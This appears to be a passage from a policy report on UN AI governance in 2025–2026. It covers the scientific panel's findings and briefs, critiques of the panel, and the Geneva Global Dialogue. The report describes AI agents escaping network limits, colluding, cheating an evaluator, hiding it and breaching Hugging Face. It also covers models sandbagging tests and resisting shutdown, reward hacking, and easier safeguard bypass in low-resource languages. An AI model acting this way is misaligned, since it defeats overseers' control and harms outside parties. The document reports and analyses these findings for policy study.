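Ukraine abstained for a reason unrelated to the American complaint. Its representative supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying that he managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding its support from the other 39 experts.

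The American charge that the two bodies amount to regulation does not fit the resolution, under which the panel cannot prescribe policy and the dialogue cannot bind anyone. A better argument for the American position is that the bodies could lead to rules later, because the panel supplies evidence, the dialogue looks for common understandings, and the Compact's review could turn those understandings into commitments. Some supporters hoped for this. Panama's foreign minister, for example, had welcomed both bodies in September and called in the same speech for an international regulatory framework. But the United States could refuse such rules when someone proposed them, without opposing the scientific panel.

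Supporters defended the panel. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), said that developing countries needed impartial scientific advice to manage risks and design their own policies, and regretted the vote. Several close American allies, including Israel, South Korea and Australia, backed the European Union's statement. China, whose own 2024 resolution was about capacity building, wanted the panel to treat it as a "core issue".

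Kratsios repeated the American position eight days later at an AI summit in New Delhi, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

On the day of the vote, the United Kingdom's representative said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. The representative asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

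## 2026: What the scientific panel has published

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Governments expected a report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva four months later. The members wrote one in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July.

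The panel's report has 58 pages and 386 references. Its findings cover seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in research, health, education and farming; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance.

The report contains small errors that suggest haste. The reference list includes the International AI Safety Report twice. The executive summary compares today's jobs with those of 1945, but the economics chapter uses 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". None of these errors affects a main finding, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them. The members planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publication.

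The General Assembly had barred the panel from prescribing policy, and its members made no formal recommendations but came close. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a global AI fund "may help" countries pool the resources to develop AI. They also called a UN platform for talks among frontier developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". These passages are the best evidence for the American view that the panel exceeds the UN's mandate. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticized the proposed fund from the other side, arguing that a fund relying on contributions from dominant technology firms would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign infrastructure.

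### What the members found about frontier AI

The main warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The panel says part of the problem is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Unlike makers of drugs and aircraft, frontier AI developers do not have to satisfy independent assessors, so the public depends largely on their goodwill.

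The tests are also becoming less useful. A model may have seen the answers during training, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle new questions. The best models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests no longer show which model is more capable.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, is harder to deal with. A model with this ability could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, on a person's instructions or on its own. The tester could not then tell from a low score alone whether the model lacked the skill or hid it.

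Researchers are working on ways around this. Some read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Others train a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outsiders can do that with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than usual.

The panel relied on METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, for its account of the pace of progress. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an agent completes about half the time. That length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since, which the panel summarised as a doubling every four to seven months. The panel wrote that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

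The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to stop people from shutting them down. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can act this way but are poor evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

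Developers are also using AI to build new AI systems. They reportedly generate 75% of their new code with it, and the members thought the resulting speed-up in AI development would make loss of control more likely. On one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The members treated these results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

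The panel's most concrete example of a skill that helps both attackers and defenders came from cybersecurity. In 2025 Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. In April 2026 it fixed 423, using advanced models that included Anthropic's Mythos. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws faster than human teams can repair them, so developers gave only selected organisations access to the strongest of these models. A company can no longer restrict access this way once it publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The panel's members judged that such a company has almost no means of preventing misuse.

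On biological weapons, the members reported that AI is gradually lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the size of the danger remains poorly understood. Their caution was reasonable given the evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In that study's randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about 2026 models. The panel left out military aspects, as its mandate requires.

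The members counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics. Few include any measure of whether they work. Some have no measurement tools, and others track only inputs. The members warned that governance could become symbolic, a description that fits several texts the UN has produced since 2019.

Citing the UN's trade and development agency, the panel also repeated a figure the UN often uses, writing that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This is the Advisory Body's count from 2024, but it appears here without its qualifications. Readers of the panel's report would conclude that these countries had no part in any serious discussion of AI, which the original count did not show.

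Much of the rest concerns who does and doesn't benefit from AI. In Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students took part in a trial of AI help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot had practice scores 48% higher than students without AI, but did worse than them once they had to work without it. A version that gave hints and guided students through the steps raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later disadvantage. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

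### How quickly the figures aged

The panel reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Anthropic let the model use tools, which can raise a score, so this result may not be strictly comparable with the panel's 45%.

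The panel put AI models' score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, at 88%. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that models had reached 94% by September. That gain halves the share of problems the best models get wrong, from 12% to 6%.

Drawing on Stanford research, the panel reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. In August the same researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), put the gap with their peers at 19%.

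The members knew this would happen and described the report as a snapshot that would need revision. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will by then complete tasks about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long.

The broader findings have held up better than the numbers. Later scores are consistent with the claim that tests are becoming too easy for models, which score 94% on one of them. A yearly report can still give a finance or health ministry a sound picture of the problem. Officials who want to know what the newest models can do will need more frequent updates, which the panel can provide only through thematic briefs.

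### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents from OpenAI had carried out the break-in during a test of their hacking skills.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a series of failures between May and July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and communicated with agents that were supposed to be separate from them. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and a second company. No human directed the individual steps.

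The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that considers loss of control of AI the world's most pressing problem.

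On 1 July the panel warned that tests of single agents would miss dangers that arise when agents interact, including collusion. OpenAI's agents had already been misbehaving for weeks. The panel's members had no way to find out, because the existing system of oversight gives the panel no right to see companies' internal results.

#### What the evidence was

The members worked from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents, and did no testing of their own. METR is independent, but OpenAI had brought it in, along with another research group, Redwood Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR was to answer a specific set of questions in a short review, and that METR itself said explicitly that this was not a full inquiry into root causes.

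In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them, rather than stealing the answers.

Only one agent appears in the OECD's public record of the same event. Software writes the summaries in the OECD database from news coverage, and the panel listed the database in July among the independent sources on AI incidents. Such records are useful for counting incidents, but someone still has to investigate the serious ones.

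#### What the members concluded

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together outside the laboratory.

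The members attribute the problem partly to training. Developers reward a model for high scores, and the model may learn to get them without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable models are better at finding such loopholes and hiding their use, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

They also thought that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. They reviewed practices in other dangerous industries, such as aviation's incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and presented these as options without recommending a remedy. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the panel, warned that such practices may not be enough for agents that are more autonomous and harder to monitor.

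#### What they left open

The members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They held that the incident, in which the agents were stopped, proves neither that people will be able to stop more capable agents nor that they will fail. They also left open whether today's safeguards would work against agents able to understand and plan around them.

The panel's press release is more dramatic, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one company's tests over three months. The record strongly supports the narrower claim that many agents broke rules together and concealed some of it without step-by-step direction. The agents' reasons are less certain because investigators inferred them largely from text the agents wrote, and the panel had cautioned in July that such text may not be a faithful account of their reasoning.

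Still, the brief came out exactly two months after OpenAI's admission, which is very fast for the UN, and it gave every government the same account of a failure inside a private company. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post revisions at the same address, with earlier versions listed below.

### The brief on capacity building

A later brief covered what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN, the UN's network of innovation staff, summarised the brief's findings in a notice dated 20 November 2026, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. According to the notice, countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and systems made for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. It also describes counts of computers and training courses as an incomplete measure, because results also depend on expertise, relevant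 data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI.

The panel found that in some languages with little digital text, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in English may therefore overestimate how well they work in other languages. The panel also noted that countries can check this themselves using test sets written with native speakers.

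The subject also has exactly the emphasis that China and the Group of 77 had pressed for. Neither brief's topic was on the list of likely topics that the members published in July, which included the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. A brief on that last topic would be the most useful for judging the UN's own record.

### Beside the International AI Safety Report

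The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio wrote with Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl and many others, came out in February 2026, five months before the panel's report. The two projects compare like this:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | The panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
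| Contributors | More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Subject | General-purpose AI: what it can do, its risks and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Main audience | Governments taking part in the AI summits | All 193 UN member states, through the Global Dialogue and the Assembly |

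On frontier AI, the panel's July report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report published in February. The panel took its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", from that report. Governments that act early lack evidence, and governments that wait for it may act too late. The panel also cited the February report for the claims that safety depends on developers' goodwill, that AI can diverge from human goals, and that existing governance instruments are insufficient. The July report adds little about loss of control.

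The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is open to the objection that the UN has paid for a second version of something that already existed. In its *FAQ*, the panel says it fills a gap because it is a permanent global body, while others produce one-off reports or work for a limited time. This is only partly convincing, because the International AI Safety Report has had two annual editions, with shorter updates in between.

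The stronger case for the panel is who takes part in it. The summit report grew out of a meeting of invited countries, whereas the General Assembly appointed the panel and can question its co-chairs. The panel's members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and its work covers subjects that a safety report would treat briefly or not at all, such as farming, school teaching and the thousands of languages in which AI works poorly. Most countries lack the experts to assess a frontier model themselves, and they may give more weight to an account from a body they helped appoint than to one that grew out of a British summit, even if the science is the same.

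The UN issued the executive summary in its six official languages but posted the full text only in English and French.

The panel can also report on particular events, as it did in its September brief on a single incident, while the International AI Safety Report covers the state of the research. If the two projects continue side by side, the UN can add most on frontier AI with briefs of this kind, and the panel's annual reports could refer to that report for the rest.

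### Who pays the panel, and what members declare

The listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that had also supported the Advisory Body. The panel said it could not have done its work without them.

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that a list of names reveals very little. The panel had not published amounts, conditions, the split between money and help in kind, or declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but complained that the public had to take its independence on trust.

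The UN can partly answer its critics. The panel's members are UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations University employed the three people who helped with drafting and editing, but they answered to the panel on content. Neither UN officials nor governments review or approve the findings, which addresses the doubt Tucker and colleagues had about whether governments could filter the text as they do at the IPCC.

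For information on panel members' private interests, the UN relies on mandatory declarations that it does not publish. Other scientific bodies go further. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

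Four days after the first brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the panel assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such ties do not prove bias, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A donor with a stake in an AI company might want the panel to praise its products, or to stress dangers that only a large company can afford to manage. The panel's texts do not especially favor the industry. The members wrote that public safety rests on developers' goodwill, and in September they said that a leading company had neglected basic security practices. Even so, once the UN admits that conflicts exist, it has little reason to keep the declarations private. Publishing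 them would take almost no effort and would let outsiders judge for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also asked the panel to publish how it weighs evidence and handles disagreement. The United Kingdom's representative had requested the same on the day the General Assembly appointed the members. The Assembly created the panel to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but the report mostly presents a single agreed view. Some of the 40 members, who come from many disciplines, must have objected to particular findings, and governments would benefit from knowing which findings were disputed.

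Critics are only partly right about the report's evidence. They pointed out that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models but relies on developers, or groups close to them, for its own figures. The estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing comes from METR, which does not build frontier models. The criticism applies better to the cybersecurity findings, which come largely from Anthropic's own pages, although Mozilla published the Firefox figures. Gill, whose office runs the panel's secretariat, made matters worse by describing the report's findings as "independently verified" in the panel's July press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), when the panel had summarised other people's research and verified none of it.

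Finally, the critics want a stronger separation between the scientists and Gill's office, which has its own policy aims and whose staff also raise the money. The arrangement for drafting and editing staff is a start, but the whole secretariat would need the same protection.

The critics have connections too. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article, but the panel has not published similar disclosures for its own members.

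### Faulty machines or careless companies

Other criticisms are about blame. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped those words in 2023. The panel's definition, under which AI systems "perceive, learn and act", mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio makes the same criticism of the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed" sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users. Companies trained the chatbots that way and chose to release them.

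The point about wording is fair, and so is Salvaggio's complaint that the panel hardly mentions the workers who label data and moderate content. But the panel did address companies, writing that private firms make the decisions about training, safeguards and release, and that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from AI's influence on public debate.

Salvaggio also argues that warnings about extinction are free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound powerful. This is difficult to test, because if praise and alarm both serve the industry, nothing the panel published about advanced AI could count against the theory.

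The brief on Hugging Face revived the dispute. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that nothing had malfunctioned. They said OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They accused the panel of presenting ordinary negligence as a technical mystery and of reading human motives into machine-written text. The panel had warned that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour. The critics replied that it then forgot its own warning, for example when it wrote that agents had "willingly" given up a reward to benefit the group.

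The panel was less one-sided than this suggests. In its press release it called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and in the warning about wording it traced the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, testing and deployment. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why some of them hid what they had done. A company that repaired only its network would still have agents inclined to try to get out and to hide what they had done.

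The critics have a stronger case on the law. The members acknowledged that civil liability can make companies pay for unsafe conduct, but they stressed how hard it is to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues would have started with liability, because it needs no agreement about distant catastrophes. A court may soon test whether the difficulties are as serious as the panel thought. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

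## July 2026: The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The first Global Dialogue, which states had promised in the Compact, took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had been preparing it as co-chairs since October 2025. The General Assembly's rules required them to produce only a summary of the discussion.

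### What people asked for beforehand

In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, published *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They warned against "two days of scripted national statements" and proposed a plan for a more useful meeting.

López and Tammsaar spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments and others, and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

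*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. The split makes sense, since most governments represent countries that import AI and lack the staff to test it.

But respondents meant different things by "safety". CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian university centre and an international network concerned with human rights online, wanted the meeting to look beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological weapons and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. In Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners asked for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or society. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that most respondents were worried about frontier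 AI risk. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, defined success mainly by who took part, and wanted industry there on an equal footing with governments.

The Assembly had prescribed seven topics, which the co-chairs compressed into four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights

The co-chairs gave each side of the split its own session, with opportunities and divides on the first afternoon and safety and human rights on the second day. They moved the implications of AI to the front from third place in the Assembly's resolution. This order fits the governments' ranking better than everyone else's, although the co-chairs may have had other reasons for it. They also merged safety with the topic of making countries' rules compatible, which strongly influenced what people said in the safety session.

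### Who came

Attendance was broad, but the official counts differ. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. On the first day, Tammsaar told journalists there were more than 4,000 participants from 1,800 organisations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Gill told delegates that more than 4,000 people had registered, so the higher figure probably includes people who did not attend. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

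The meeting's clearest achievement was attendance by countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives. If all 163 delegations came from UN member states, at least 88 of these 118 countries were in Geneva.

The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland attended, along with the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini. China sent its industry minister. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office.

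Each country had three minutes to speak, and heads of government and speakers for groups had five. Microphones switched off automatically when the time ran out, cutting off the Group of 77's speaker partway through her fourth proposal and Strickland as she was inviting other countries to join the United States. Some delegations never got to speak. As Camelli and de Mooij had feared, speakers in the government plenaries gave scripted statements, but the thematic sessions also had panel discussions.

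### What the governments said

Strickland talked mainly about getting people to use AI. She argued that companies understand where the technology is going and governments do not, so voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach to AI security that is "agile enough". She also offered to spread American AI through bilateral deals with partner countries. She did not mention the UN or its scientific panel, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

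Her tone was milder than Kratsios's at the Security Council in 2025, but her position was much the same. She is right that companies know more than governments about their own models. However, this also supports the opposite conclusion. A member of the scientific panel who presented its findings the day before had described the same gap and called for reliable independent auditing. The American government does not always rely on voluntary cooperation. It had recently placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models, a decision that Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, criticised on 1 July.

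China's minister called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance. In the opening plenary, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he proposed equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more open-source AI, and joint work on rules that balance development with safety. He presented Chinese open models such as DeepSeek as a way for poorer countries to adopt AI cheaply. He did not discuss the risk of misuse that the scientific panel had linked to publishing model weights.

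He also invited the delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. There, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. China can support both the UN dialogue and the new organisation, but an organisation based in Shanghai would give it far more control than it has in the General Assembly.

Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official speaking for the European Union, said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities nobody had imagined a few weeks earlier. He warned that AI that helps run a power grid could also help criminals damage it. He offered to share the EU's experience with its AI law but did not ask other countries to adopt anything similar.

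Uruguay's ambassador, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that AI was "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted permanent support for capacity building, voluntary financing, and a Dialogue that led to practical work. Indonesia's minister summed up a common view as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister explained that his country lacks power, connectivity and expertise, yet others expect it to meet the same standards as rich states, so it must either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind.

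Some developing countries, however, wanted strong rules. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that people could audit and enforce. Bahrain's minister said that his country was leading exploratory work on a study for a global AI treaty. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of states that promotes capacity building, proposed a framework through which countries would share risk-assessment tools and safety-testing data. Among the proposals from developing countries, hers came closest to dealing with frontier AI risk. She also demanded that states refrain from unilateral economic measures, an issue related to the sanctions dispute that had delayed the Compact in 2024.

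### Frontier AI in the plenary and the safety session

Guterres put safety first among his four priorities. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, but did not say who should write them or by when. He was more specific about children, proposing an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies.

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told delegates that the current path was "seriously dangerous" and that governments needed to wake up, but made clear that this was his own opinion. His co-chair, Ressa, called the panel's findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to agree on them.

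Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing and a former member of the Advisory Body, said his team had tested whether language models follow widely accepted ethical principles. The models scored about 98% when the researchers asked each question once, but 58% when they asked it in a hundred different ways. A company that relied on the first test would greatly overestimate how well its model behaves. Zeng called for red lines and said that none of the problems experts were discussing five years earlier had been solved.

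Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the company keynote in the closing session. He said that AI had advanced faster than its governance over the past 12 months, and that the risks were already growing in cybersecurity and would grow in biology. Microsoft estimates that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the South. Smith wanted governments to make their rules compatible, saying that companies cannot navigate a patchwork of them. Compatible rules would also lower Microsoft's costs. He made no commitment about testing or releasing Microsoft's models.

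The safety session on 7 July was the obvious place to discuss frontier AI risk in detail. Paula Bogantes, Costa Rica's technology minister, chaired it with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners. The transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the opening speakers concentrated on "interoperability", meaning that countries keep their own rules but can understand and use one another's safety evidence. The facilitator compared this to a travel plug adapter.

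Bogantes had the most concrete plan. She said the world needed "a common way to prove" that developers were following AI principles, rather than more principles. She wanted countries to work before the 2027 meeting on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Later, they could recognise one another's audits. She also proposed that AI agents carry a verifiable identity, and that people be able to trace who had given an agent its task and withdraw its permissions. These measures would help to contain a misbehaving agent, provided it could not get around them.

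Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, said that officials had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with guidance from Southeast Asian countries and found far more in common than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, gave an example of how difficult such comparisons could be. When he tried to use AI to match up rules from different places, he found that "transparency" in an international technical standard meant that a developer could explain a model's decisions, while in the EU's AI law it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could meet one requirement and fail the other, so officials would have to compare the specific measures that each set of rules requires.

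All of this is useful for hospitals, banks and companies that operate in many countries. It helps less with the most capable models, because making rules compatible does not make them stronger, and few governments have any rules for frontier developers. Nobody in these opening exchanges discussed what governments should do about a company that cannot control its agents. OpenAI's agents began their break-in at Hugging Face four days after the meeting closed.

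### Four areas of "emerging convergence"

The co-chairs named four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table shows whether each one includes an actor, an action and a date.

| What the co-chairs observed | Actor | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access | None | Weigh risks and build capacity, with no details | None |
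| Countries remain unequal in computing power, data and skills, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are "essential" | None | Invest and cooperate, with no amounts | None |
| Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system | None | Consider them | None |
| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation | The UN | Convene, as it already does | None |

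None of the four areas passes the test. The only actor named is the UN, and only for something it was doing at the time. These sentences do not bind any government, because the co-chairs wrote them without negotiating the text.

The omissions matter more for frontier AI. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in any of the four areas, and neither do frontier models, testing or loss of control. Yet most groups outside government had ranked safety first, Guterres had put it first in his speech, and it had its own session.

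Camelli and de Mooij had proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a framework that governments would negotiate, with six annexes. Under the first, regulators would work with the scientific panel to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would set shared risk categories, thresholds above which developers had to disclose information, and a minimum level of transparency. Other annexes covered false information, access to computing power and data, and making national rules compatible.

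They expected this to take at least until the second meeting, so it would be unfair to blame the co-chairs for not producing it in two days. But the first meeting could have shown which annexes had support. The areas of convergence include capacity and compatible rules, which gives two of the annexes a basis. They include nothing to support the evaluation framework, even though Guterres and Bogantes had both asked for parts of it. Common tests for frontier models would have been hard to describe as a point of agreement when the United States wanted voluntary cooperation with its companies and the largest group of states wanted to talk about development.

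The meeting had two small practical results. The co-chairs set up an AI Partnership Hub, where governments and organisations can list existing projects and look for partners. UN agencies also launched an expanded online catalogue of the UN's AI work. Tomas Lamanauskas of ITU said that it held more than 1,000 initiatives. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO said that 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities dealt with capacity building, and that only 87 initiatives involved more than one entity. The low number of joint initiatives suggests that the UN's own work on AI is as fragmented as the global rules it wants to connect.

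### How participants judged it

Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy experts on 23 July. Several described the outcome as a glass half full, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because the UN was about to get a new secretary-general.

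Civil society groups praised the co-chairs' openness in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. But at a workshop right after the meeting, participants complained that they could not tell how their contributions had affected the result, according to the Global Network Initiative. Their complaint is fair, because although the consultation was unusually wide, the four areas match the governments' priorities much more closely than the other groups' first choice.

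Aneja and Gupta were the sharpest critics. They argued that the Dialogue treated more access to AI as good in itself, seldom identified who was responsible for harm, and had no way to turn discussion into obligations. The second criticism accurately describes the four areas of convergence. The third is true, but it applies more to the rules that states adopted in 2025 than to the meeting. They also complained that the Dialogue largely left out AI in warfare. The Assembly had excluded military AI, though Guterres demanded a ban on autonomous weapons in his speech. They described the United States as absent or marginal. It did attend, but its short speech supports calling it marginal.

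Aneja and Gupta want the next meeting to separate questions that still need debate from harms that researchers have already documented, and to use those harms to set expectations for frontier companies, including mandatory disclosure. This would fit the existing format, since governments could agree on a list without writing a treaty.

### New York, May 2027

Gill said the second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the staff for Geneva, and Gill's office, ODET, will take over. ODET also serves the scientific panel, whose report the meeting receives.

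Two new co-chairs will run the preparations. They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, because they must consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance for the Compact's review. López said the Geneva summary and the panel's work would be the starting point. On frontier AI, the panel's findings and the safety session's proposals give them much more material than the four areas of convergence do.

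Switzerland will host the next summit in the separate series that began at Bletchley Park. It starts on 21 June 2027, about seven weeks after the New York meeting. Governments that want commitments on frontier models could pursue them there, with fewer countries taking part.

The Dialogue has no mandate beyond its New York meeting in May. Participants in the July discussion noted the mismatch with the panel, whose members serve for three years. Gill told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations", but the General Assembly will decide whether it continues when it reviews the Compact, after the New York meeting. Governments will therefore seek common understandings in New York without knowing whether they will meet again to check if anyone has acted on them.

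## 2021–2026: Ethics assessments, money, computing power and standards

At the Geneva Dialogue, governments made capacity building their top priority. UNESCO already assessed countries' readiness for AI on request, and UN bodies also offered a network of training centres where governments could look for partners and a catalogue of technical standards. Guterres had also proposed a fund to pay for skills, data and computing power.

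### UNESCO's recommendation

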